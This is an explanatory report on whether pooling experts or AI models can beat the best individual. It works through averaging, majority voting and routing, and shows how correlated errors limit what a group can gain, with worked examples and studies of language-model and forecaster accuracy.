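# Can pooling the best human experts in each field produce superhuman judgment?

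## What it means for pooled experts to beat the best individual

Aggregation, or pooling, means turning the judgments of several people or models into one judgment by a stated rule. The rule might be to average a set of forecasts, take a majority vote among doctors, or send each question to whoever knows the subject best. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have long studied these rules as a way to get better answers from fallible people. Pooling now matters for AI too, because language models learn from the writing of a great many experts, which makes each model something like a pool. The people who supervise these models also need to know whether a group of specialists can check work that no single specialist could have produced.

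Pooling experts is worthwhile because knowledge is scattered among many people. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy runs on "never exists in concentrated or integrated form" and that each person holds only an incomplete part of it. He was thinking mostly of local knowledge, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty, but technical knowledge is scattered too. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, begin by observing that experts specialise more narrowly as problems get harder, so even the best know only one small area well.

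If nobody masters more than a small part of the whole, "superhuman" could mean better than the typical expert, the best expert, or the right expert for the question, and these are very different achievements. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient and order tests. It reached 81.9% accuracy on 304 hard teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Twenty-one physicians averaged 19.9% on 56 of those cases, and the best scored 41%. But all 21 were generalists, and they worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. In ordinary practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The paper raises the question of whether it is fairer to compare the system with one physician or with a hospital's whole team. Microsoft's newer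 results, which Revell (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, again compare the system with general physicians and put it at more than twice their accuracy on complex cases.

### Judgment, error and correlation

Here, a judgment is an answer to a question that has a right answer, whether or not anyone knows it yet. Its error is the distance between that answer and the right one. On a yes-or-no question, an error is a wrong answer.

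Errors come in two kinds. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain them with teams of friends at a shooting arcade, five to a team, who share one rifle and fire one shot each. A team whose shots all land off target in the same direction has a bias. If the shots scatter widely, the team has noise. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist among the three, gave the formula that joins them in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

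mean squared error = bias² + noise²

"Squared" means squaring each miss before averaging, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Suppose a team's shots centre on a point 3 centimetres left of the bull's-eye and spread around that point with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The mean squared error is then 9 + 16 = 25. The spread, or noise, is often the larger part, and people tend to underestimate it. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same case, but the actual difference was about 55%.

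Averaging can reduce noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. The value of a pool therefore depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Two judges are independent if one judge's mistake on a question gives no clue to whether the other has made it too. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges err on the same questions in the same direction. It ranges from 0 for independent judges to 1 for identical ones, where the second judge adds nothing.

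AI models can come close to that extreme. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI ran a contest on 23 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. A pool of the two models would have solved only those five.

### Which human to beat

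Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives the most careful list of standards. He wrote the four standards for a computer trained on human answers, but they apply just as well to a panel of people. All four use mean squared error over a set of questions.

- *Weak:* the system's error is no larger than the error of the individuals, averaged over all of them.
- *Medium:* the system does at least as well as the group's average answer. Here one averages the answers to each question first and measures the error afterwards.
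- *Strong:* the system does at least as well as the best individual, meaning the one member of the group with the best record over all the questions taken together.
- *Super-strong:* the system does at least as well as the best answer in hindsight. For every question one takes the most accurate answer that anyone gave, and one can pick it out only after learning the truth.

Despite their names, the standards don't quite run in order from easiest to hardest. Cunningham points out that medium and strong can't be ranked in general. Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote of the three is right only 81.6% of the time, so the best individual is much harder to beat. If the three were equally skilled, the vote would be harder to beat than any of them. Even the super-strong standard is not always the hardest. Suppose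 one house appraiser always comes in $10,000 too high and another always comes in $10,000 too low. Their average is exactly right, so it beats the better of their two answers on every house. A yes-or-no vote can't beat the better answer, because the winning answer is always one that somebody gave.

Researchers in different fields have settled on different standards, often with little discussion. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a statistical test of whether a model beats the average human annotator, which is the weak standard. The standard is higher in forecasting, where recent studies define "superforecaster level" as the combined prediction of several expert forecasters, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) sets out two terms used by psychologists who study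 teams. A team shows weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best one.

The choice can settle the verdict. In Epoch AI's contest about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours for the 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and team scores ran from about 13% to 26%. At least one team solved 35%, if one counts every problem that any team got right. OpenAI's model scored 22%. It therefore beat the average team, fell short of the top team, and fell well short of the best answer in hindsight. Epoch AI thought the 35% too generous to the humans, since it gave them eight attempts against the model's one. (The contest says little about AI today. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached about 88% on the hardest tier of a corrected FrontierMath, after an audit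 found errors in 42% of the original problems.)

Designers of other tests have faced the same choice. Epoch AI reports that at least two people solved each evaluation task in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while the average human score was 60%. Either result could fairly count as the human level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers of the successor test moved the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player.

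Cunningham's list leaves out the matched specialist, the expert whose field covers the question and who is identified before the answer is known. Someone with a hard question would look for this person. A patient with an irregular heartbeat, for example, wants a cardiologist, not the doctor with the best average over all of medicine, and can't ask for whichever doctor will turn out to be right. Giving each question to its matched specialist and taking that person's answer is called routing, and it is only as good as the matching. Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but added that this was "merely shifting the difficulty to the problem of selecting the experts".

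### Three specialists and three hundred questions

An example with invented numbers shows how these standards differ. A heart specialist, a cancer specialist and a nerve specialist each answer the same 300 yes-or-no questions, 100 from each field. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 70% of the time in the other two. Within each field their errors are independent.

Each specialist gets 90 + 70 + 70 = 230 of the 300 questions right, or 76.7%. All three score the same, so the average and best individuals are equally good here, and the weak and strong standards coincide.

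Now let them vote. Every question has one specialist at 90% and two outsiders at 70%, and the majority is right in three cases:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441.
- The specialist and exactly one outsider are right: 0.9 × (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.378.
- The specialist is wrong and both outsiders are right: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049.

These add up to 0.868, so the vote is right 86.8% of the time, ten percentage points more often than its best member. This improvement didn't require members to learn anything new or anyone to know who was good at what.

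Routing each question to the specialist in its field, such as heart questions to the heart specialist, does better still, scoring 90%. The vote scores lower because the outsiders sometimes overrule the specialist. Out of 1,000 questions, they outvote a correct specialist 81 times (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) and correct a mistaken one 49 times. The net loss of 32 questions is the gap between 90% and 86.8%.

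All three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9% of the questions, so at least one is right on the other 99.1%.

| Standard | What sets the bar | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average individual | 76.7% |
| Strong | The best individual | 76.7% |
| Medium | The majority vote, standing in for an average | 86.8% |
| Matched specialist | The expert in the question's field | 90.0% |
| Super-strong | The best answer in hindsight | 99.1% |

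A system that scored 88% on these questions would beat each of the three experts and their vote. But if its accuracy were the same in every field, it would give worse advice on heart disease than the heart specialist.

Part of the 99.1% is luck, as with any hindsight score, and that part grows with the size of the group. Three people who answer by tossing coins will include at least one right answer 87.5% of the time, and ten will do so 99.9% of the time, though none of them knows anything. In the example, no rule that uses only the three yes-or-no answers can be right more than 90% of the time. Even when both outsiders disagree with the specialist, the specialist is right 62% of the time (0.081 against 0.049), so the best policy is always to follow the specialist. To get past 90%, the experts would have to share more than their answers, such as their reasons or how sure they are.

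The vote's 86.8% depends heavily on the experts making their mistakes independently. If the two outsiders on each question always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned the other fields from the same textbook, they outvote the specialist whenever the specialist disagrees with them. The vote is then right only 70% of the time, which is worse than any of the three would do alone. Routing still scores 90%, since it never consults the outsiders.

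### Three ways to gain, and a name for the result

A group can outdo its best member in three ways. Averaging lets the members' separate errors cancel, and voting is the yes-or-no form of it. Routing sends each question to a specialist in its field. Combining brings together knowledge that no one person has in full, as when a diagnosis depends on one fact from cardiology and another from oncology. The example includes averaging and routing but can't include combining, because each of its questions belongs to a single field.

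In this report, a system is *weakly superhuman* if it outperforms every individual expert but a group of specialists can still check much of its work. Despite the similar name, this is a higher bar than Cunningham's weak standard, which requires only that a system beat the average person. A weakly superhuman system also meets his strong standard. The category matters for scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

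The system that scored 88% fits the description if the three specialists can catch a fair share of its mistakes. Each of them is still more accurate than the system in one field. A system that scored 95% in every field would beat the matched specialists too, and it might still qualify, because checking an answer can take less knowledge than finding one. Yin and colleagues describe a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can confidently rule out heart disease. If the system has diagnosed heart disease, the cardiologist can reject its answer.

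## How averaging cancels independent errors

Averaging is the simplest way for a group to outdo its members. In the classic example, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) ranked 787 of the guesses and took the middle one, the median, as the crowd's answer. It was within 1% of the true weight, and Galton concluded that democratic judgment was more trustworthy than one might have expected.

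The mean guess in Galton's ox-weighing competition was even more accurate than the median. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the original papers and found small copying errors. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208. The mean, which Galton had left out of his article, was 1,197. Only one competitor guessed that figure, so the mean tied the guess that turned out to be best and beat the other 786.

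Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that this was a crowd of experts. Galton replied that nearly 800 people, some of them wildly wrong, could hardly all be experts, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. The crowd's expertise remains unclear, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same whether or not its members were experts.

### When a majority vote helps

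The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the yes-or-no case in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists the assumptions of his jury theorem. There are two possible answers, exactly one is right, and both are equally likely beforehand. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the right answer, the voters choose independently, and the majority decides. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows, approaching 100%.

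To find that chance for an odd number of voters N, one adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), for h from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h people out of N. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

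| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75.3% | about 98% |
| 51% of the time | 51.5% | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 24.7% | about 2% |

In the bottom row, voters are right less than half the time, so the theorem works in reverse and a bigger group is more likely to be wrong. This can happen even when the voters are competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that someone who is right about most questions may still be wrong about most questions of a particular kind, such as trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying.

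Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but they have all heard the same witnesses. If one witness misleads them, many will make the same mistake, and adding jurors will not correct it.

Real voters also differ in skill, and then a majority may do worse than its best member. Suppose the best of three independent voters is right with probability b and the other two are each right with probability q. The vote departs from the best member's answer only when the other two both disagree with it. They overrule a right answer with probability b(1 − q)² and a wrong one with probability (1 − b)q². The vote beats the best member only if the second number is larger, which means:

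b / (1 − b) < (q / (1 − q))²

If the weaker two are each right 60% of the time, the right-hand side is 1.5² = 2.25, so the vote beats the best member only if that member is right less than about 69% of the time. If the weaker two are each right 70% of the time, the limit rises to about 84%. The specialists in the earlier example were right 90% of the time, which is above that limit, so following them beat the vote.

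A majority vote can be less accurate than its average voter. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one voter who is always right and two who are right 28% of the time. Their average accuracy is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the perfect voter is outvoted whenever the other two are both wrong.

### Error minus diversity

Averaging numbers comes with a guarantee that voting lacks. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 in work on neural networks:

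group's squared error = average member's squared error − variance of the guesses

The "group's squared error" is the squared error of the mean guess. The variance measures how far the guesses spread around that mean. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls the formula the Diversity Prediction Theorem and calls the variance "diversity".

The proof takes a few lines. Call the truth t, one member's guess x and the mean guess m. The member's error has two parts, x − t = (x − m) + (m − t), and squaring it gives:

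(x − t)² = (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t)

Averaging each term over all the members turns the left side into the average member's squared error. On the right, the first term becomes the variance, and the second remains the group's squared error because it is the same for every member. The last term vanishes because the members' deviations from the mean add up to zero. Moving the variance to the other side gives the formula. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the formula in the same way for weighted averages.

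Suppose the truth is 100. Here are two groups of three people:

| | Guesses of 80, 110 and 125 | Guesses of 99, 130 and 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean guess | 105 | 123 |
| Average member's squared error | 375 | 833.7 |
| Variance of the guesses | 350 | 304.7 |
| Group's squared error | 25 | 529 |
| Squared error of the closest guess | 100 | 1 |

The first group's mean is closer to the truth than any of its guesses, because the low guess offsets the two high ones. In the second group, one person is almost exactly right, so the mean is less accurate than that person's guess. A mean can beat the closest guess only if the guesses fall on both sides of the truth and their errors roughly cancel.

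A variance is never negative, so the mean is never worse than the average member. In both groups it is much better. But the formula guarantees only Cunningham's weak standard, so the mean may not beat the best individual.

A crowd can beat its average member without being very accurate. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's. When they reanalysed a sports-betting experiment, the crowd met this standard even though its members were biased and its predictions were not very accurate.

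Because the formula subtracts the variance, more disagreement helps only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average member's squared error. Suppose a fourth person joins the first group and guesses 200. The variance rises from 350 to about 1,955, but the average member's squared error rises more, from 375 to about 2,781, so the group's squared error rises from 25 to about 827.

The mean guess of the ox's weight was correct to the nearest pound, so the average squared error of the individual guesses was almost equal to their variance. Wallis gives the standard deviation of the guesses as 61.9 pounds. A typical competitor was therefore wrong by about 62 pounds, and averaging cancelled nearly all of that error.

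The formula describes a set of guesses once the truth is known, but predicting how much error will cancel requires an assumption such as independence. If N judges are unbiased, independent and equally skilled, the expected squared error of their mean is one judge's divided by N. The typical error therefore halves with four judges and falls to a tenth with a hundred. For 787 guesses with a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, the typical error of the mean would be 61.9 / √787, or about 2.2 pounds. The actual result is consistent with a crowd that had almost no shared bias, but guesses about one ox can't show that crowds usually have so little.

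According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, this form of the formula holds only for squared error and an arithmetic mean. It doesn't cover the median, which Galton preferred. The guarantee can also fail under majority voting, because a wrong majority can outvote someone who is always right.

### When two judges beat the better one

To learn when averaging meets the strong standard, it helps to start with two unbiased judges. The better judge's errors have standard deviation σ. The worse judge's have standard deviation kσ, where k is at least 1, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their equal average is half the sum of their errors, so its expected square is:

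(σ² + k²σ² + 2ρkσ²) / 4

The better judge's expected squared error is σ². The average is more accurate if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 4, dividing by σ² and subtracting 1 leaves a short condition:

k² + 2ρk < 3

Solving for k gives the largest gap in skill at which averaging still pays, √(3 + ρ²) − ρ:

| Error correlation ρ | The worse judge's typical error must be less than |
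|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the better judge's |
| 0.25 | 1.50 times |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times |
| 1 | 1.00 times |

At a correlation of 1 the average can never win, and two equally good judges merely tie with their own average.

Suppose two house appraisers have typical errors of $10,000 and $15,000. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about $9,000, so including the weaker appraiser helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is as accurate as the better appraiser alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about $10,900, so the client would do better to ignore the weaker appraiser.

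The client could instead give the weaker appraisal less weight. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) covers two forecasts with unequal weights. With the best possible weights, including the worse judge improves the result whenever ρk is less than 1. For the two appraisers at a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the weaker one is one seventh, which lowers the typical error to about $9,800. The gain is small, and the client must know both appraisers' error rates and the correlation between them to achieve it.

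Equal weights need no such estimates, which is one reason they are popular. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, lists this among the advantages of simple averaging. It also reports Timmermann's conclusion that simple averaging's performance depends strongly on the ratio of the forecasters' error variances, which is k² for two judges.

The comparison so far assumes that the client knows which judge is better. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted combination is almost always preferable to picking the best member, unless one can identify that member for certain. If the judges' errors are independent and typically 20 for the worse judge and 10 for the better, the ratio of 2 is above the limit of 1.73, so the better judge, with an expected squared error of 100, beats the average, with 125. But a client who picks the better judge only 90%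 of the time should expect a squared error of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 130. Picking beats averaging here only if the client chooses correctly more than about 92% of the time.

The same trade-off between skill and correlation applies when adding a judge to a larger group. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that a group gains most when its members' errors are opposed, with one tending to be too high when another is too low, rather than independent. A less skilled judge who errs differently can therefore be a better addition than a more skilled one who makes the same mistakes as the rest of the group.

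For example, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best five AI forecasts to average on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. They could use up to three forecasts from each of five language models, and they scored all 101 possible combinations. The best combination had two forecasts from a model they had trained further on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

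Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that the rest of the team could make up for losing either one. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no margins of error for them. They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which tends to inflate its score. They consider their ranking of the models by importance more reliable than the exact gaps.

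## Why shared errors limit what a group can gain

With two judges, the correlation between their errors determines whether the weaker one is worth including. Error correlation also limits how accurate a larger group can become, however many people join.

Suppose n judges are unbiased and equally good. Each judge's errors have variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, so the product of their errors averages ρσ². The group's error is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n squared errors, worth σ² each on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different judges' errors, worth ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives:

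variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as the number of judges grows. We can treat each judge's error as the sum of a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and a part that all the judges share, with variance ρσ². Averaging cancels the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. On any one question the shared part acts like a bias, but its size and direction change from question to question. If the judges also have a constant bias in common, its square adds to the group's expected squared error.

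A group of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to the formula above shows how many independent judges a correlated group is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is positive, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6 independent people, and adding more people with the same correlation can never raise that above five. Three language models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2 independent models.

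| Error correlation ρ | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The result is usually credited to Clemen and Winkler. Their 1985 paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Survey statisticians already used the same quantity to work out how much information a sample of similar people provides.

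Even a small correlation between people's errors limits how much a group can gain. At ρ = 0.2, a group of ten has a typical error 47% below one person's, compared with 68% below if their errors were independent. Expanding the group from ten to a hundred then adds the equivalent of only about 1.2 independent judges. For a large panel, reducing the correlation improves accuracy far more than adding people.

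### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts in a field share much of the training that makes them experts. They learned from the same textbooks and often from the same teachers, so they all learned the textbooks' errors. They also work from the same data. Economists who forecast growth start from the same official statistics, and if the statistical office later revises those figures, all their forecasts will have been off in the same direction. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a study of how a decision maker should pool experts' opinions, treats this kind of shared information as the reason those opinions depend on each other.

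Experts in a field also share errors because they read the same literature. A false finding misleads everyone who has read it, and a failed experiment that nobody published is missing from every specialist's knowledge. Experts also have an incentive to stay near the consensus, because being wrong alone looks more foolish than being wrong along with all their colleagues.

Similar causes may lead language models to share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they learn from much the same internet text, are fine-tuned on human feedback in similar ways and have similar architectures. Spiro didn't test which of these matters most.

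### How correlated forecasters are

Spiro gave three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The training data may have included some of the answers, but the mean was 0.78 with 154 suspect questions removed.

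All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average did too, by about 11 points. Extremizing, which moves a pooled probability away from 50%, would not remove this shared lean.

However, the 0.77 figure overstates how many mistakes the models share. Forecasters who give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will all be off by 50 points in the same direction, so their errors correlate perfectly even though none of them has made a mistake. Some of the correlation between any two forecasters comes from this kind of luck, which pooling can't remove.

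Luck can't explain all of the correlation. The models' Brier scores (average squared errors) were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions. So about half of the models' squared error was avoidable, whether they reasoned badly or lacked news that the crowd had. If the models shared only luck, I would expect a correlation nearer 0.5 than 0.77.

Spiro puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make the models three to five times as alike as people. But Spiro did not measure that range, and credits it to a 2014 paper by the psychologists Mannes, Soll and Larrick. Their 2012 manuscript, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, suggests higher correlations, at least among experts. It compared about 31,700 laboratory estimates of things like temperatures, distances and prices with about 28,000 forecasts of the US economy by professional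 economists. Averaging beat the average judge by 37% in the laboratory but by only 21% among the economists.

The variance formula converts those percentages into rough correlations. In a large panel of equally good, unbiased judges, the typical error of the mean is √ρ times that of one judge, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The economists' average had 79% of the average economist's error, which implies a correlation of about 0.79², or 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the laboratory panels. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging fifty economists reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. Some of that correlation is luck, since an unexpected oil shock throws off every forecast at once. The models' errors are clearly highly correlated, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are several times more correlated than those of human experts.

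### Thirty copies and fifteen models

Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, allow a cleaner test of the formula. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models and measured each error in powers of ten. They asked each model the same question hundreds of times, so they could separate the error it makes every time from the error that varies between attempts.

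When a model answered the same question repeatedly, most of its error was the same each time. The errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies of a model gave only as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

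Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which shifted their estimates towards about a million. This bias accounted for only about a sixth of the typical model's repeated error, so most of that error came from something more specific to each question. After three rounds of debate, copies of a model disagreed 93% less, but their repeated error was as large as before.

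Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only small models and turned off the extended reasoning that stronger models use, so their exact figures may not hold for the best current systems.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using their answers to multiple-choice tests. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

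Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so people would also agree on them more often than random picking predicts. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, they more often give the same wrong answer. This is also a problem for anyone using one AI to grade another.

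### What correlation does to a vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much shared errors can reduce the gain from a majority vote. It tested 15 models, without web search, on 305 four-option questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%. A majority vote scored 84.3%, which beat 11 of the models but fell well short of the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If models with these accuracies had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

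At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer but that no voting rule can recover it. The claim about voting is better supported than the one about knowledge, because at least one of many answers can be right by luck. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The gap between 84.3% and 98% is a better measure of how much correlation reduced the models' accuracy.

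Adding more models would not close such a gap. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that under a simple model of correlated errors, a group's error rate stops falling at a floor above zero. In their model, each AI has a hidden score on each question:

score = √ρ × (a part common to all the AIs) + √(1 − ρ) × (a private part)

Both parts vary from question to question along a standard bell curve, and an AI answers wrongly when its score falls below a cut-off that matches its error rate. In a very large group the private parts even out, so the common part alone decides what share of the AIs get the question wrong. On some questions the common part is so low that more than half of them do, and the majority is wrong. If each AI is right with probability α, above one half, the chance of this is:

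error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. No rule that uses only the votes can do better. When each AI is right 80% of the time, the floor is about 3% at ρ = 0.2 and about 13% at ρ = 0.55, the average correlation that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for 12 models on medical questions. Under Condorcet's theorem, the error would fall to zero as the group grows, but the theorem applies only to independent voters.

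### When forecasters all miss on the same side

Forecasts of AI progress are a human example of shared error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd.

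| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

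The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

If every group's forecasts are too low, pooling them can only give an answer that is too low. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, so including their forecasts would have pulled the average towards the truth. But they have an obvious interest in talking up their products, so a careful forecaster in early 2025 had a fair reason to discount what they said.

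Todd's account of the mistake shows how able people can make the same one together. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also overlooked that, on a steady trend, a score can double from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%. Other forecasters had the same charts and could easily have reasoned the same way.

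Most of these five misses stem from one trend that moved faster than expected, so they are closer to one shared error than to five separate ones, which makes them less damning. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) reports another case, in which households predicted the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. This single episode was chosen in hindsight, and households that always expected high inflation would have seemed right then too. Still, it shows that a panel of experts can lack a view that is common outside the profession.

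### Choosing members who differ

Picking members who make different mistakes can make a group's average more accurate. By the formula, lowering the correlation between five judges' errors from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the variance of their mean from 0.68σ² to 0.44σ², which makes the typical error of the mean about 20% smaller. The more varied panel is more accurate as long as its members' individual errors are typically less than about 24% larger than those of the other panel's members.

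The candidates who differ most are often much weaker. Turkmen and colleagues compared ways of choosing five of their 12 models. The five most accurate, four of them from OpenAI, were wrong on 17.0% of the medical questions, about the same as the best single model. Choosing strong models from different families lowered the error rate to 16.3%. Penalising any overlap between models brought in some that were right only about two thirds of the time, and the error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

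Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar trade-off. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The error of a five-model team depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were and hardly at all on how correlated they were.

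Making a group larger and more varied can hurt its judgment if the added members lack skill. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that a team of the ten best AI bots in a forecasting contest trailed ten professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08.

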